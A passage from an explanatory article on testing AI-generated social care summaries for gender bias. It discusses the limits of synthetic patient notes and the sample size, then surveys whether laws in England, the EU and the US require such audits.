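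The notes contain no real patient data, so suppliers and researchers can use them without access to confidential records. They also allow tests on a whole series of notes, whereas Rickman's portraits had no more than 500 words. But they describe hospital stays rather than years of social care, and no clinician has reviewed the released set in full.

Synthetic notes can also reflect the habits of the model that wrote them. GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy until the team fixed it. The notes may also contain none of the biases in how real staff describe women and men. The sample of 70 patients is small. With ten runs of each version, it would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 0.18 points on a 10-point severity scale, under the assumptions in the earlier sample size calculation.

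### Do any rules require a test?

No rule in England, the EU or the US appears to require a swap audit of care summaries specifically. Rickman's study argued that regulators should make it compulsory to test language models in long-term care for bias, as Technology Magazine reported in 2025. Some broader duties may still apply:

- **England:** The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A council that never checked its summarising tool could face a similar challenge.
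- **EU:** The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases. A tool that helps a public body decide who qualifies for care could count as high-risk, but one that only prepares material for a human assessor might be exempt.
- **US:** A federal rule issued in 2024 told healthcare organisations that receive federal funding to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support clinical decisions. It did not prescribe a particular test.
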